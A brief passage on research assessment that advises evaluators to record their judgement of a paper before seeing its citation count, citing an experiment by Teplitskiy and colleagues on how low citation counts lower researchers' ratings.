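Evaluators can keep their judgement of a paper more independent of its citation count by writing the judgement down before they see the count. The experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues supports this order, since researchers rated a paper lower when they were shown that it had a low citation count. If the written judgement and the citation percentile disagree, evaluators can look for the reason in the passages that cite the paper.
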